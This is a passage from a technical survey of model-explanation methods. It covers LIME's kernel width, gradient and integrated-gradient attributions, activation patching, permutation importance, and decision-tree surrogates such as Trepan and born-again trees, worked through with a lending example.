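An even simpler model shows why the width belongs to the target and not just to the algorithm. Suppose a model returns *x*³, and someone wants to explain its output at *x* = 0. If an algorithm samples *x* uniformly between −*h* and *h* and fits a line, then with enough samples the slope approaches

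E[*x* · *x*³] / E[*x*²] = (*h*⁴/5) / (*h*²/3) = 0.6*h*²

The slope is 0.6 for *h* = 1 and 2.4 for *h* = 2, while the gradient at 0 is 0, because each value measures a different property of the same curve.

Once *h* is fixed, the remaining error is estimation error. With *h* = 1, the fitted slope typically misses 0.6 by about 0.03 with 100 random samples and by about 0.003 with 10,000. Adding samples will not move it to 2.4 or 0. LIME's run-to-run variation is estimation error. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this variation as the most frequent criticism of LIME, but fixing it would not tell a user which width to choose.

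*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers a linear model's true coefficients as the sample grows, if it uses the raw feature values instead of ranges. The kernel width then makes no difference, so a linear model hides LIME's sensitivity to it.

For other models, the limit depends on the settings. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that LIME's scores for tabular data settle around fixed values as the sample grows, and treats the neighbourhood's width and the number of ranges per feature as the main free parameters. *GLIME* (2023) gives a sample size that guarantees a result close to the limit. That size includes the factor e^(4/*σ*²), where *σ* is the width. The factor is about 1.2 for a width of 5 and about 520 for a width of 0.8. This is a worst-case guarantee, but a narrow neighbourhood does give most samples almost no weight, so changing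 the width changes both the limit and the error in estimating it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) say in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that an approximation is fully specified only once someone has chosen the region it covers and the family of simple models. Few users make these choices deliberately. LIME's default kernel width for tabular data is ¾√*m*, where *m* is the number of features. According to *Green LIME*, this value presumably worked best in the developers' experiments. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* misreports the default as √(0.75*m*), which for 100 features gives 8.7 instead of 7.5.

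In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on 80% of a German credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers and explained its predictions for the rest. When they halved the width from the median distance between borrowers, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of those changes may be sampling error, because a coefficient near zero can change sign between two runs at the same width. The result is still a good reason for a lender to record the width.

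Several variants of LIME aim to make its explanations more stable. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that best combines fidelity and stability for each input. This may produce steadier scores, but explanations of two inputs can then estimate different quantities because their widths differ. GLIME moves the weighting into the sampling step, drawing nearby inputs more often instead of sampling widely and giving most of the samples little weight. With the same weights and no other penalty on the coefficients, this reduces the error without changing the quantity being estimated.

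### Interchangeable parts

LIME is one member of a larger family of algorithms that explain a prediction with a local surrogate. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"), divide any such algorithm into three parts that a developer can swap separately. Swapping a part can have quite different consequences:

| Part | LIME's choice for tabular data | An alternative | What the swap changes |
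|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable representation | Ranges of values | Raw values | The target: the score becomes a slope instead of a comparison between ranges |
| Data sampling | Random ranges, then a random value within each | A sampler that stays close to the input | The target, unless new weights compensate |
| Explanation generation | A linear model with few features | A shallow decision tree | The method: the user receives conditions instead of scores |

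When LIME uses ranges, its score for debt shows whether a debt between 20,000 and 40,000 helps the applicant compared with a debt outside that range, but not what effect another 1,000 of debt would have. Sokol and colleagues criticise an earlier attempt to improve LIME's sampling for overlooking this difference. That work switched off the ranges in its experiments, so in their view it did not compare its method with LIME as designed.

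They also trace one source of LIME's instability to its use of ranges. A model can't process "debt between 40,000 and 60,000", so LIME has to draw a specific debt from that range each time. Sampling raw values first and then sorting them into ranges avoids this step. Fixing the random seed also makes the explanation repeatable, but it repeats any error in the first run.

The choice of surrogate matters most when the model's decision boundary is complicated. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, a linear surrogate gave the two features weights of −1.10 and 0.69, which Sokol and colleagues say carry no particular meaning. A decision tree fitted around the same point followed the boundary better and produced conditions such as "the first feature is at most 0.265".

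### Gradients, integrated gradients and replacement

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Software can compute the gradients for every input of a neural network in a single backward pass, which takes far less computation than running the network thousands of times. Gradients are useless for the lender's model because the output of a set of trees is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

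Neural networks have flat regions too. Consider a model that returns *a* up to a limit of 1:

*g*(*a*) = min(*a*, 1)

At *a* = 3, the gradient is 0. It describes the effect of only tiny changes in *a*, so it can't be relied on for large ones. Multiplying it by the change in *a* predicts that replacing 3 with 0 would have no effect, but the output falls from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *b* to the input *x*. The score for feature *i* is

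(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × (average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path)

Between 0 and 3, the gradient of *g* is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this average by the change of −3 gives the correct effect of −1. A computer averages over a finite number of points, which introduces estimation error. The estimate is −0.9 with ten evenly spaced points and −0.99 with a hundred.

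With more than one feature, integrated gradients and replacement measure different quantities. The table gives exact scores for two models at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The replacement score is the drop in output when one feature changes from 1 to 0 and the other stays at 1.

| Model | Gradient | Replacement | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
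| min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Moving both features to the baseline lowers the output by 1 in both models. In the first model, a high output requires both features, so replacing either one alone lowers it by 1, and replacement counts the same drop twice. In the second, either feature is enough, so replacing one has no effect, and a user might conclude that neither matters. Integrated gradients assigns half the drop to each feature in both models, so its attributions don't show whether the output requires both features or only one.

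An algorithm that uses gradients and one that only runs the model can also estimate the same quantity. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. For the model *x*³ at 0, with normally distributed noise of variance *s*², the average gradient is 3*s*². A line fitted to the model's outputs on the same noisy inputs also has a slope of 3*s*² on average. Stein's lemma extends this result to other smooth models. The two values can differ when the noise isn't normally distributed. With uniform noise between −*h* and *h*, the average gradient is *h*², but the fitted slope is 0.6*h*².

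LIME in its usual form does not match the gradient. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives formulas for both on a simple text model that uses attention, a mechanism that weights each word's influence. The formulas differ considerably. Five runs of LIME with default settings gave values close to those its formula predicts, so the difference on that model does not come from using too few samples.

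### Components inside a language model

Researchers who study the internals of language models score components, such as attention heads, instead of input features. The most direct way is activation patching. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and save one component's output on the second prompt. The researcher then reruns the first prompt with that output in place of the component's own. If the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks, the component carries information that distinguishes the prompts.

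This method applies replacement to a component inside a model, and it also needs a removal rule. A researcher could set the component to zero or to its average over many prompts, and each choice defines a different effect.

Patching every component separately takes one run per component, or 10,000 runs for 10,000 components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It runs both prompts, computes the gradients in one backward pass, and approximates the effect of changing a component from *a* to *a*′ as

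(*a*′ − *a*) × (gradient of the output with respect to the component at *a*)

Activation patching measures its target directly, while attribution patching approximates it. The approximation can fail when, for example, a component's value goes from 3 to 0 and the rest of the model responds like *g*(*a*) = min(*a*, 1). Activation patching then gives an effect of −1, but attribution patching gives 0, and repeating the calculation would not reveal the error.

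Averaging the gradient as only that component moves from 3 to 0 would recover the −1, but each component would need separate runs, which would lose most of the saving in computation. Versions that need less computation move the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other and collect gradients for all the components along the way. They avoid many flat regions, but averaging along a shared path doesn't generally give the effect of replacing one part alone, as the two-feature table shows.

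Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compared algorithms of this kind in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five language models. Gradient-based attribution and algorithms that learn which parts of the model to mask were among the best at finding the components and connections that a task depends on. This supports using gradient-based attribution, which takes less compute, to search for important parts. However, the benchmark measures how well the selected parts account for the model's behaviour, not how closely attribution patching approximates the effect of each individual patch.

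### Shuffling a feature and retraining without it

The lender's risk officer may want to know which features matter across all applicants. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much worse the existing model performs. Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) trains a new model without the feature and compares the two models' performance. Both methods rank the features, and both rankings could be labeled "global feature importance".

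In the earlier copied-feature example, the model uses only *x*₁, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. Suppose *x*₁ also determines whether an applicant repays, so the model's predictions are always correct.

| Feature | Loss of accuracy after shuffling | Loss of accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 50 percentage points | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling *x*₁ reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Retraining without *x*₁ doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model can use *x*₂ instead. An engineer worried about a failing data feed needs the first column of results. A manager deciding whether to stop paying for the feed needs the second, although retraining without both features would reduce accuracy to 50%.

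Shuffling a feature and retraining without it can give different importance scores even if the features are unrelated. Suppose an outcome equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, each feature has variance 1, and the model predicts the outcome perfectly. Shuffling *x*₁ raises the mean squared error to 2, because the model relies on a wrong value. Retraining without *x*₁ raises it only to 1, because the new model can use the average of *x*₁ instead. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling still raises the error to 2, but retraining raises it only to 0.19.

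Shuffling and retraining also have different sources of estimation error. Shuffling depends on one random reordering, which the lender can repeat with little computation. Retraining needs a new model for every feature, and the result can vary with how well each training run goes.

Amoukou and Brunel use retraining to build explanations for smaller groups of cases. They are concerned with models that switch between two formulas. In the lending case, such a model might score employees on income and business owners on assets. An employee's LIME explanation may still give weight to assets, because the random samples include business owners. They consider this a flaw and show that Shapley values have it too. Their algorithm, R-LOCO, groups cases for which leaving out each feature has similar effects, then averages the importance scores within each group.

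Their complaint is better understood as an argument for a different target. A linear model fitted to both employees and business owners should give some weight to assets, because assets affect the output for some of them. Whether an employee should see that weight depends on what the lender wants to tell her.

### Two unifying accounts

Two theoretical accounts try to describe these algorithms in a single framework. Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed in *Explaining by Removing* (2021) that many of them differ only in three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, formalise this idea more precisely and classify existing algorithms by the same choices. For example, permutation importance and LOCO both explain the loss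 on a dataset, but permutation importance uses the marginal removal rule, while LOCO removes features by retraining the model without them.

The summary step alone can change the result. The last section's model, *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), has eight possible groups of present features and so eight outputs. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, list several formulas for turning such outputs into scores. Three of them give:

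| Summary | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ | Score for *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when only this feature is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average output of the groups that include this feature | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

All three calculations use the same outputs and the same zero baseline, and none involves sampling. The account therefore provides a useful test of whether removal-based algorithms aim to compute the same quantity. They do if they make the same three choices, including the same reference data.

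Lin and colleagues treat gradient-based algorithms as a separate category from removal-based ones, because a gradient can be computed without removing any feature. They also say that every removal-based algorithm gives the same feature scores for two models that return the same output on every input. This is true of the baseline, marginal and conditional removal rules that they analyse, but not of path-dependent TreeSHAP, which Gevaert and Saeys include in their framework with its own removal rule.

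The other account does cover gradients. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju argued in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that eight popular algorithms, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simple function near the input. The algorithms differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the mismatch between the function and the model, which can be done by comparing either outputs or gradients.

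Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be best for every neighbourhood. The model *x*³ illustrates why. The table gives the mean squared error of two lines through zero:

| Neighbourhood | Line with slope 0 (the gradient) | Line with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.023 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.00000014 | 0.0012 |

Each line has the higher fidelity on one of the two ranges, so the comparison depends on the neighbourhood. A report that an explanation has "high fidelity" is incomplete if it doesn't give the neighbourhood.

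Local function approximation is the more useful of the two accounts for choosing between LIME and gradients, because it makes the width of the neighborhood around the input explicit. It is less useful for global importance, because the loss of accuracy after retraining without a feature does not approximate the model near any input. Neither account helps a user decide which question to ask, but both require a developer to state choices that would otherwise appear only in the code.

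### Disagreements between algorithms

Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often feature scores conflict in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and used the answers to define six measures. The simplest is the share of the top few features that two explanations have in common. Stricter ones also require the features to have the same sign or rank. Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on four datasets of tables, text and images. The algorithms' explanations often conflicted, and data scientists in a separate online study often resolved such conflicts with ad hoc rules.

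The study showed that practitioners face conflicting scores, but a measure of agreement cannot show why the scores conflict. For the model min(*a*, 1) + 0.5*b* at the input (3, 1), the gradients are 0 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1 and 0.5. Both explanations are exact, but they rank different features first, so their agreement on the top feature is zero.

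The definitions of the six algorithms make it possible to sort many of the conflicts without running them:

| Comparison | Same target? | Possible estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and gradient × input | No | Only rounding |
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | No, unless the slope is constant | Random noise in SmoothGrad |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | No, unless the model is linear and the baseline is zero | Too few points on the path |
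| LIME and KernelSHAP | Only with matching features, replacements and weights | Random samples in both |
| LIME with two different widths | No, unless the model is linear | Random samples in both |
| Two runs of LIME with the same settings | Yes | Random samples in both |

Most of the study's comparisons were therefore between different targets. A practitioner can check a conflict by running each algorithm several times and then increasing the number of samples. For *x*³ at 0, two fits with *h* = 1 and 100 samples typically differ by about 0.05, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows. But a fit with *h* = 1 and one with *h* = 2 differ by about 1.8 regardless of the number of samples.

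*How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?* (Ribeiro, Cardoso and colleagues, 2024), a later study, shows the problem with ignoring targets when comparing methods. It compared the global rankings from six software tools on one diabetes dataset of 768 patients. When the study permuted 4%, 6% or 10% of the test data, the rankings from all but one tool were sensitive to the changes. But some of the tools score features by the model's accuracy, and the neural network's accuracy fell from 74% to 57% at the lowest level of permutation, so a change in an accuracy-based ranking may be correct. The paper distinguishes scores based on the model's output from scores based on the correct labels, but its comparison includes both.

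The best evidence comes from experiments that compare algorithms on a fixed target. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) compares two algorithms for finding the linear explanation with the lowest error in a given neighbourhood. The explanation may use only a set number of features and must match the model's output exactly at the input. One algorithm uses a general-purpose solver that can prove its answer is the best. The other starts from a simple explanation and improves it step by step, each time keeping only the largest coefficients and restoring the exact match at the input.

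Both algorithms received the same 5,000 samples for each of 160 predictions across 16 datasets. Their average errors agreed to three decimal places on 12 datasets, and the step-by-step algorithm's error was at most 6% higher on the other four. The step-by-step algorithm took less than 0.15 seconds, while the solver sometimes reached its 120-second limit, though the step-by-step algorithm had the advantage of running on a graphics processor.

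LIME had a lower error than the solver on several datasets, such as 0.094 against 0.104 on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. LIME can have a lower error than even the best answer to the solver's problem because it does not have to match the model's output at the input, and it failed to do so in all 160 cases. The further it was from matching, the larger its apparent advantage over the solver (correlation 0.92).

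Koriche and colleagues conclude that LIME did better because it was solving an easier problem. Comparing their own two algorithms is fairer, although two algorithms with equal errors may still give different explanations. If income and debt are closely related, one algorithm could select income and the other debt, with almost the same error. A lender that switches from one algorithm to the other should compare the selected features as well as the error.

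## Decision-tree approximation and the algorithms that build the trees

Feature scores don't show how features combine. If the lender's model rejects people with high debt only when their income is low, a ranking with debt at the top won't show the risk officer that condition. Decision-tree approximation gives her a flow chart that imitates the whole model. LIME's surrogate only has to match the model for cases close to one applicant, but this tree has to match it for everyone, so the tree will be large unless the model is simple or some mismatch between the two is acceptable.

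### Size, inputs and loss

The target is the solution to an optimisation problem:

minimise E[*ℓ*(*T*(*X*), *f*(*X*))] over all trees *T* with at most *k* splits, where *X* follows the distribution *D*

Here *f* is the black box, and the loss *ℓ* penalizes mismatches between the tree and *f*. If the loss is 1 for every disagreement and 0 for every agreement, the best tree is the one with the highest fidelity on *D*. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) replaces the fixed limit with a penalty added to the loss, proportional to the tree's depth or another measure of complexity.

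Suppose a model accepts an applicant only if her income is high enough (*x*₁ = 1) and her debt is low enough (*x*₂ = 1):

*f* = *x*₁ AND *x*₂

The table compares three trees on two distributions. In the first distribution, all four combinations of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equally likely. In the second, *x*₁ always equals *x*₂, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely.

| Tree | Fidelity on all four inputs | Fidelity where *x*₁ = *x*₂ |
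|---|---|---|
| No split: reject everyone | 75% | 50% |
| One split: accept if *x*₁ = 1 | 75% | 100% |
| Two splits: accept if *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1 | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of one split, the best possible fidelity is 75% on the first distribution and 100% on the second. As with a local surrogate, a fidelity figure means little without knowing which inputs were used to measure it. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which is about attempts to copy a model by querying it, reports fidelity separately on uniformly drawn inputs and on test data.

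The best tree also depends on the loss. Over all four inputs, a tree that rejects everyone and one that splits on *x*₁ have equal fidelity, but the first wrongly rejects (1, 1) and the second wrongly accepts (1, 0). If a wrong acceptance counts twice as much as a wrong rejection, rejecting everyone is better. If the trees return probabilities and the loss is squared error, the split is better, because it reduces the error from 0.1875 to 0.125.

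Researchers use a tree's size as a proxy for how hard it is to read. Guidotti and colleagues found that papers often measure complexity by depth or the number of rules, but that none reported experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation.

### An ordinary tree learner

The simplest algorithm runs the black-box model on existing data, replaces the real outcomes with the model's predictions, and passes the result to a standard tree learner such as CART. CART tries every feature and threshold and picks the split that most reduces the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels. It then repeats this within each new group.

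For *x*₁ AND *x*₂ on all four inputs, the impurity before splitting is 0.375. Splitting on *x*₁ creates one group with impurity 0 and another with impurity 0.5. Their average is 0.25, so the gain is 0.125.

This algorithm needs only the model's outputs and runs the model once per example. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) applies it to a classifier for the nodes of a graph. The paper fits a single shallow tree of preset depth to the classifier's predictions, then combines the paths that end in the same class into one logical formula.

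CART doesn't guarantee the best tree, because it chooses each split without looking ahead. Suppose a model accepts applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions. If all four combinations of the conditions are equally common, splitting on either condition alone doesn't reduce impurity. A learner that stops when no split reduces impurity would return a single leaf with 50% fidelity, although a tree with three splits would match the model exactly.

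CART also has less data for choosing each split as the tree grows deeper. If 1,000 applications divide evenly at each split, only about 31 remain in each group after five levels. The black box could label any number of synthetic applications to provide more data.

### Trepan's queries

Trepan makes use of this. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe an algorithm that treats the black box as an oracle:

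1. Label the training examples with the network's predictions and start with a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf with the highest value of *reach* × (1 − *fidelity*), where *reach* is the share of inputs that arrive there.
3. Invent new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, and ask the network to label them, until there are at least 1,000 examples to choose a split from.
4. Split the leaf and repeat. Stop at a leaf once it almost certainly contains a single class, and stop altogether at 15 splits.

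A leaf that receives 10% of inputs and has 50% fidelity scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. Trepan splits it before a leaf that receives 40% of inputs and has 90% fidelity, which scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04.

A Trepan split can also test several conditions at once, such as "at least two of these three". A Trepan tree can therefore represent *x*₁ AND *x*₂ with one split ("at least two of these two"), which gives it 100% fidelity on the four possible inputs, compared with 75% for a one-split CART tree. Because a single split can contain several conditions, Craven and Shavlik report the number of conditions as well as the number of splits.

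The Trepan experiments used four datasets and networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. The trees matched the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples and had 9 to 12 splits on average. On a task of recognising protein-coding DNA, Trepan's tree had 10 splits and 36 conditions. C4.5, a standard learner trained on the real outcomes, produced a tree with 155 splits that was slightly less accurate. On another DNA task, Trepan used fewer splits than C4.5 but twice as many conditions.

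Trepan samples each feature separately, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. If *x*₁ always equals *x*₂ in that data, Trepan will still query the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its tree will test both features. CART uses only (0, 0) and (1, 1) and stops after one split. The two algorithms therefore approximate the model on different inputs.

### Model extraction with active sampling

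The algorithm in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) keeps more of the relationship between features. It first fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training inputs. Each component treats the features as independent, but the mixture can capture a correlation, for example by placing one component near (0, 0) and another near (1, 1).

The algorithm then grows the tree greedily, as CART does, but for every split it draws fresh inputs directly from the part of the distribution that satisfies the tests on the path to that split. An earlier algorithm by Breiman and Shang drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that failed those tests. To get 1,000 inputs for a leaf that one input in a thousand reaches, that approach needs about a million draws.

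Bastani and colleagues prove that, if no two splits are exactly tied, the tree converges to the one the greedy procedure would build with unlimited data as the number of samples grows. This guarantee concerns estimation error, and the greedy tree may not be the best tree of its size.

In their tests, fidelity was higher than CART's on all twelve combinations of task and model. For classification, they measured it with the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. The gap was small for a forest trained on a skin-disease dataset (0.970 against CART's 0.967) but larger for one trained on 97 prostate cancer patients (0.900 against 0.818), where CART had very little data to learn from.

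The main example was a forest that predicts diabetes risk. Its F₁ score against the real outcomes was only 0.24, but a tree that imitated it could still help someone find the forest's faults. One problem the tree revealed, which a physician confirmed, was that the forest had treated a correlation as a cause.

### Born-again trees

When the model is a set of trees, an algorithm can build a single tree that matches its predictions exactly instead of approximating them. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest tree that gives the same class as the ensemble for every possible input. This reverses the usual problem by fixing fidelity and minimising size.

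The algorithm needs every threshold and leaf in the ensemble. The thresholds cut the input space into cells, and the ensemble's decision is constant within each cell. With three thresholds for income, two for debt and one for years in the job, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells. These combine into 180 box-shaped regions. A region whose cells all have the same class needs no split. For any other region, the smallest depth is

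1 + the larger of the depths needed for its two parts

for whichever split makes this number smallest. The algorithm works through the regions recursively and stores each answer so that it never solves the same region twice. It also uses bounds to skip splits that cannot improve the result.

Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even checking that a proposed tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. Ten features with ten thresholds each produce about 26 billion cells.

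The tests used forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, on six datasets. Finding the shallowest tree took 39 seconds on a breast cancer dataset and under a second on each of the others. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes on the breast cancer data. A faster version does not guarantee the minimum size, but its tree still gives the same prediction as the forest for every input. It took 0.28 seconds on average and produced trees with about 20% more leaves than the minimum.

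The exact trees were often too big to read. A forest had 51 leaves in total on average, while the shallowest equivalent tree had 567, and the one for breast cancer had 2,279. Many of those leaves covered combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training examples on one side, which cut the average to 33 leaves and lowered average accuracy from 80.4% to 80.3%.

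The smaller trees still match the forest on every training example, because those examples reach the same leaves as before, but they may disagree with it on other inputs. Most of the reduction in size therefore came from requiring the tree to match the forest on fewer inputs.

| Algorithm | Access to the model | Guarantee | Main cost | Reported fidelity | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
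| CART on the model's predictions | Outputs | None | One model run per example | F₁ of 0.82 to 0.97 in tests by Bastani and colleagues | Set by the user |
| Trepan | Outputs | None | Up to 1,000 or more queries per split | 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples | 9 to 12 splits |
| Model extraction | Outputs | Converges to the greedy tree | A fresh sample for every split | F₁ of 0.84 to 1.00 | 31 nodes in the diabetes example |
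| Born-again tree, least depth | All thresholds and leaves | Same class on every input, at minimum depth | Grows exponentially with the number of features | 100% on every input | 20 to 2,279 leaves |

The fidelity figures come from different models, datasets and measures, so only the first and third rows allow a direct comparison.

### Exact and nearly exact trees since 2025

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends exact conversion to neural networks. Many networks consist of units that output zero when a weighted sum of their inputs is negative and otherwise output the sum. A tree can test the sign of each sum in turn, and once all the signs are known, the network reduces to a single linear formula. The paper's algorithm, RENTT, builds this tree from the network's weights, using less time and memory than an earlier implementation.

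The resulting tree is exact but hard to read. Each test involves many features at once, such as "0.3 × income − 0.5 × debt is above zero", and a network with only 20 such units can have up to about a million combinations of signs. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand and that large image networks remain difficult to convert. They therefore compute feature-importance scores from the tree and give users those instead. This makes RENTT's tree a step in a feature-importance algorithm rather than an explanation itself.

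Size is also the obstacle for large tree ensembles. *PACE* (2026) notes that a tree that matches an ensemble exactly may still be very large in practice, while smaller surrogate trees aren't guaranteed to match it. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) calculates that 500 trees of depth six, as many trees as in the lender's model, amount to 32,000 rules. On a survey of American households, such an ensemble explained 55% of the variation in income, and a single readable tree explained 28%. The single tree was trained on the survey rather than the ensemble, so the gap doesn't measure fidelity, but it suggests how much a small tree can leave out.

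Other recent work keeps several trees, but fewer than the original ensemble. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes an algorithm by Emine and colleagues that gives the trees new weights and drops those whose weight is zero. The algorithm searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble disagrees with the original, adds a constraint ruling out that disagreement, and repeats until no such input exists.

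*PINE* (2026) requires the pruned ensemble's predictions to match the original's only on inputs that resemble the data. This serves the same purpose as Vidal and colleagues' pruning, but it makes that region of inputs part of the guarantee. According to the survey, Akkerman and colleagues also exclude inputs on which the original ensemble is unsure. The output is still an ensemble, so it helps a reader only if very few trees remain.

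*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) builds a tree that imitates a large language model while that model is running. The language model supervises another system and responds to its reports. The tree starts with shallow rules and deepens one only when the language model contradicts it, splitting on the first feature that distinguishes the conflicting reports. The method relies on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and sends all other reports to the language model. This makes explicit which reports the tree has a trusted answer for.

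### Different trees for the same model

Different trees can have equally high fidelity. For example, two trees can represent *x*₁ AND *x*₂ perfectly even if one tests income first and the other tests debt first.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Decision | Path when income comes first | Path when debt comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Reject | Income too low | Debt too high |
| (0, 1) | Reject | Income too low | Debt low enough, income too low |
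| (1, 0) | Reject | Income high enough, debt too high | Debt too high |
| (1, 1) | Accept | Income high enough, debt low enough | Debt low enough, income high enough |

An applicant at (0, 0) would get a letter about her income from the first tree and one about her debt from the second. Both reasons are true, since either is enough for a rejection. But each letter leaves out the other reason, so she would be rejected again if she fixed only the problem she was told about. Neither tree contains an error, because both are solutions to the same optimisation problem.

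Chance often decides which tree the user sees. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that a small change in the data can alter a split near the top, which changes everything below it. They therefore generate more data until the choice of split is reliable. The algorithm creates new inputs by adding small random changes to real ones, and the black box labels them. At each split, a statistical test estimates the probability that a fresh sample would lead to a different split. If the probability is too high, the algorithm draws more inputs.

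The number of inputs the algorithm needs depends on how close the two best splits are in quality. Halving the gap between them quadruples the number. Reducing the estimated probability of choosing a different split from 30% to 10% takes about six times as many inputs.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on artificial data with five features. They trained one random forest and approximated it 100 times with five-level trees. The trees all had the same structure only when the algorithm could draw up to a million inputs per split. Limits of 10,000 and 100,000 produced several structures. Fidelity averaged about 95% and hardly changed with the limit, so a developer who checked only fidelity would have missed the instability.

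They also used a decision tree to approximate a forest that diagnoses severe depression from an 88-item questionnaire. The original data covered only 836 people, but each split used up to 500,000 artificial inputs, and 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree. That tree reaches a diagnosis after at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time.

Bastani and colleagues measured stability differently, as the fraction of corresponding nodes that two extracted trees had in common. On the diabetes forest, their algorithm scored 0.52 with 2,000 samples per split and 0.67 with 20,000, so about a third of the nodes still differed between runs at the larger sample size. Breiman and Shang's algorithm scored 0.22 and 0.25 at the same two sample sizes.

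More samples cannot settle an exact tie. Over all four inputs of *x*₁ AND *x*₂, splitting first on either feature gives a gain of exactly 0.125, so Zhou and colleagues' test would keep sampling until it reached its limit and then pick whichever split happened to be ahead. A fixed rule, such as testing features in alphabetical order, would make the tree repeatable, but the feature it chose, whether income or debt, would be no better a reason than the other.

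Repeatability matters more when a tree is meant to explain the forest than when it replaces the forest. Zhou and colleagues note that if the tree makes the decisions itself, its path is how each decision was made, even if chance shaped the tree. This applies to a psychiatrist who uses the five-question version. We can learn little about a forest, however, from an explanatory tree whose structure changes from run to run.

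Zhou and colleagues' method also controls only one source of variation. It keeps the forest fixed and tests whether new artificial inputs would change the tree. They did not test whether training the forest on different patients would change the tree.

Another response is to show the alternatives. The survey on combinatorial optimisation describes algorithms that list all small decision trees whose error is close to the minimum, and a 2025 version lists them from best to worst so that the user can stop early. These algorithms normally learn from real outcomes, but a developer could train them on the black box's predictions instead. For *x*₁ AND *x*₂, the list would contain both trees, so the lender could see that the order of the tests is arbitrary.

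### When the tree departs from the model

The usual objection to surrogate trees is that they mislead wherever they disagree with the model. If a tree has 92% fidelity on 1,000 applications, its decision differs from the model's on 80 of them, and its reasons for those decisions don't explain the model's. The combinatorial optimisation survey cites Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. A lender that is satisfied with the tree's accuracy could use the tree to make the decisions instead of the model.

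Defenders can reply that fidelity, unlike many other qualities of an explanation, is easy to measure and disclose. The lender can run both the tree and the model on any application and withhold the tree's explanation if the two disagree.

A high overall fidelity can hide groups for which the tree matches the model poorly. Suppose the 1,000 applicants include 900 employees and 100 business owners. If the tree matches the model for every employee but only 20 of the business owners, its fidelity is still 92%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, attaches a fidelity estimate to each leaf. With 30 applications in a leaf, an estimate of 92% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but the lender can reduce that by having the model label more inputs.

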